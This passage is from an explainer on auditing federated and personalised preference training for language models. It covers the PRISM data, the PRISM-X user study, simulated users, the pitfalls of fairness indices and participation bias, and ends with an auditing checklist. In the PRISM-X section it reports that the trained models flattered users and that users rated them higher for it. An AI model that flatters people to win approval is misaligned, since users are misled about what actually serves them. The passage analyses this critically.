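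Survey answers by country cover deeper disagreements, but they are opinions about the world, not judgements of an assistant's replies. Someone who thinks Germany has too much influence in the European Union may still want an assistant to explain both sides.

The scores in the survey experiments also measure agreement with predicted answers rather than respondents' actual ones. Each country answered only some of the 2,554 questions, so Srewa and colleagues used PluralLLM's predictions of each country's answers to score the policy. The same predictor supplied the rewards during training. If its predictions for Nigeria are wrong, the policy learns those errors and scores highly on the test when it reproduces them.

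### PRISM: comparisons linked to real people

PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, avoids several of these problems. It contains 68,371 ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated answers from several language models. Each person's ratings come with demographic details and a description of their values in their own words. A federated test could treat each participant as a client, but no one appears to have published such a test.

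*PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on pooled comparisons from PRISM. The model then predicted the choices of 278 people who were not in the training data with 64.00% accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that leading reward models also struggle with personal preferences.

PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) kept 1,287 of them and had only about six conversations for each. Because participants wrote their own prompts, they didn't judge the same answers, which makes it hard to tell a conflict of values from a difference in topic. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) could not use the original data directly because its method needs several people's judgements of the same prompts.

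Small groups also make accuracy hard to measure. The United Kingdom and the United States supplied 600 participants, while 33 other national studies supplied about 900, an average of 27 each. At the roughly 19 comparisons per person used in *PEBS*, a country with 27 participants would have about 500 comparisons. If a fifth of those were held out for testing, chance alone would typically move the country's measured accuracy by 5 points. Even if the model served all 33 countries equally well, the lowest score would usually be about 10 points below the average. The margin of error for a worst-group score therefore needs to account for picking the lowest of many groups.

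### What happened when real people compared the models

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, made the comparison that most federated studies lack, though with pooled data only. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model;
- the same model after DPO on everybody's PRISM comparisons, without identities;
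- a personalised version, which also learned a short list of numbers for each participant;
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with ordinary Llama (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training, no identities | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – |
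| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on a diverse group of people. Telling them apart added only 1.5 points, and when participants ranked the models after the conversations, the difference between the two trained models was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training can personalise a little by itself, because people's questions are linked to what they like. The original dataset also had only about 45 ratings per person, which is not much to learn from. Personalisation might matter more for people who give more feedback, or on questions such as fasting where one answer cannot suit everyone. Still, the result is a reason not to expect the huge gains seen when researchers simulate clients with exactly opposite tastes.

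People can rate a model higher without being better served by it. The trained models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in the first answer raised a model's odds of being chosen by 57%. The personalised model still had an advantage over ordinary Llama after adjustment for length. Both trained models also flattered people more and behaved more like a friend, which participants preferred. A patient may rate an answer highly because it approves of their plan to fast, even if it makes them no safer.

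### Simulated participants

Because experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, many researchers use a language model to simulate the users. Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-4o simulate each of their participants, using the person's profile from PRISM.

Overall, the simulated participants scored the four models much as the real ones did, but they were much worse at predicting individuals. After reading a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time. When it held its own conversations, it did so 32.3% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. By comparison, participants' highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

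When given the real conversations, GPT-4o also ranked pooled training above personalised training, the reverse of what people preferred. Simulated users may be good enough to show that training helps, but they are a poor way to test personalisation, because its benefit depends on small differences between individuals.

### How a fairness score can mislead

Even with good data, a single number can hide who is badly served. In all three of their papers, Srewa and colleagues summarise differences between groups with a fairness index:

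$$\text{FI} = \frac{1}{1+\text{CoV}^2}$$

CoV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. An index of 1 means every group has the same score, even if that score is low.

| Groups' scores | Average | Lowest | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Nine groups at 0.9, one at 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
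| Nine groups at 0.9, one at 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.90 |

Every group in the second row is far better served than any group in the first, but the first row has the higher index. The adaptive rule in the 2025 evaluation used a threshold of 0.9, so it would have treated a model that completely failed one group in ten as sufficiently fair.

The index also changes when researchers count failures instead of successes. In the second row, the groups' failure rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the worst-served group's failure rate is three times that of the best-served group. The index is 0.86 for these failure rates, compared with 0.99 for the success rates.

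Real results also show that a higher fairness index does not always mean people are better served. In the 2025 evaluation, the model before reinforcement learning put survey options in exactly the right order only 23% of the time on average, but its fairness index on that measure was 0.97. In one set of ranking runs, the minimum rule had a higher index than the adaptive rule (0.99 against 0.97), but the worst-served country scored lower under it (0.28 against 0.31).

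Group-by-group results are useful only if they include the groups the model serves badly. *APPA* plots scores for eight countries, all 0.88 or 0.89 with Gemma. But the average across all countries is 0.861 and the lowest score is 0.843, so the plot leaves out the worst-served country unless it uses a different calculation.

### Who takes part

Benchmarks normally give pooled and federated methods the same comparisons. This leaves out the main way federated training could serve people better, which is by including those who would refuse to hand over their data.

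Suppose a population has groups of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 people. Half of each of the two larger groups would share comparisons with a central server, but only a tenth of the smallest group would, perhaps because its members fear exposure. The smallest group would then make up 2.2% of the participants. If federated training raised that group's participation to 40%, its share would rise to 8.2%. If half of those volunteers had phones that could not run the training, its share would fall to 4.3%.

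There is little evidence on how people behave. Wu and colleagues write that most users are unwilling to share their preference data, but they cite no survey or experiment. When Kirk and colleagues asked their participants about personalisation, methods that rely on people's own ratings or stated preferences scored 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from information such as chat history or psychological traits. This suggests that people would rather give comparisons than be watched, but it does not show that they would give more comparisons if the data stayed on their phones.

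The evidence is clearer that federated systems exclude people through opt-in rules and requirements such as free Wi-Fi, but how much this changes the results is less clear. People with old phones or limited internet access are probably less likely to qualify. If a group is entirely absent, no aggregation rule can add its preferences, and a test that uses only participants' data will not show that they are missing.

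An operator could measure both effects by randomly offering some people pooled collection and others federated collection, then recording who agrees and who finishes.

### A checklist for auditing without the raw data

An auditor who may not read any client's comparisons can still do the following:

1. Ask how many people in each group the operator invited, how many agreed, how many had a suitable device and how many completed a round. Secure aggregation can total these numbers without revealing individual replies.
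2. Recruit a separate panel that includes people who refused to take part or could not. Pay them to write prompts and compare answers, with their permission for the auditor to read the results.
3. Show the panel answers from the starting model, the shared model and any personalised version, in random order and without labels. Check whether the preferred answers are simply longer or more flattering.
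4. Have clients set aside some comparisons before training and test the model on them locally. If 50 people in a group each report one result, adding noise to the total for an epsilon of 1 would typically move the group's score by 3 percentage points, less than the 7 points or so that chance can. Check these totals against the panel's results, because clients can lie.
5. Choose the groups before seeing any results. Then publish each group's size, score, margin of error and change from the starting model.
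6. In a trial copy of the system, add test clients with known but unusual preferences. See whether the model learns those preferences or the defences against poisoning remove them.
7. Run the operator's code on a public dataset such as PRISM, once with federated training and once with pooled training that uses identities, to estimate what keeping the data apart costs. Ask for a signed statement from trusted hardware that the live system runs the same code.
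8. Return to the panel after several months and ask how the advice turned out, as well as which answers people liked.
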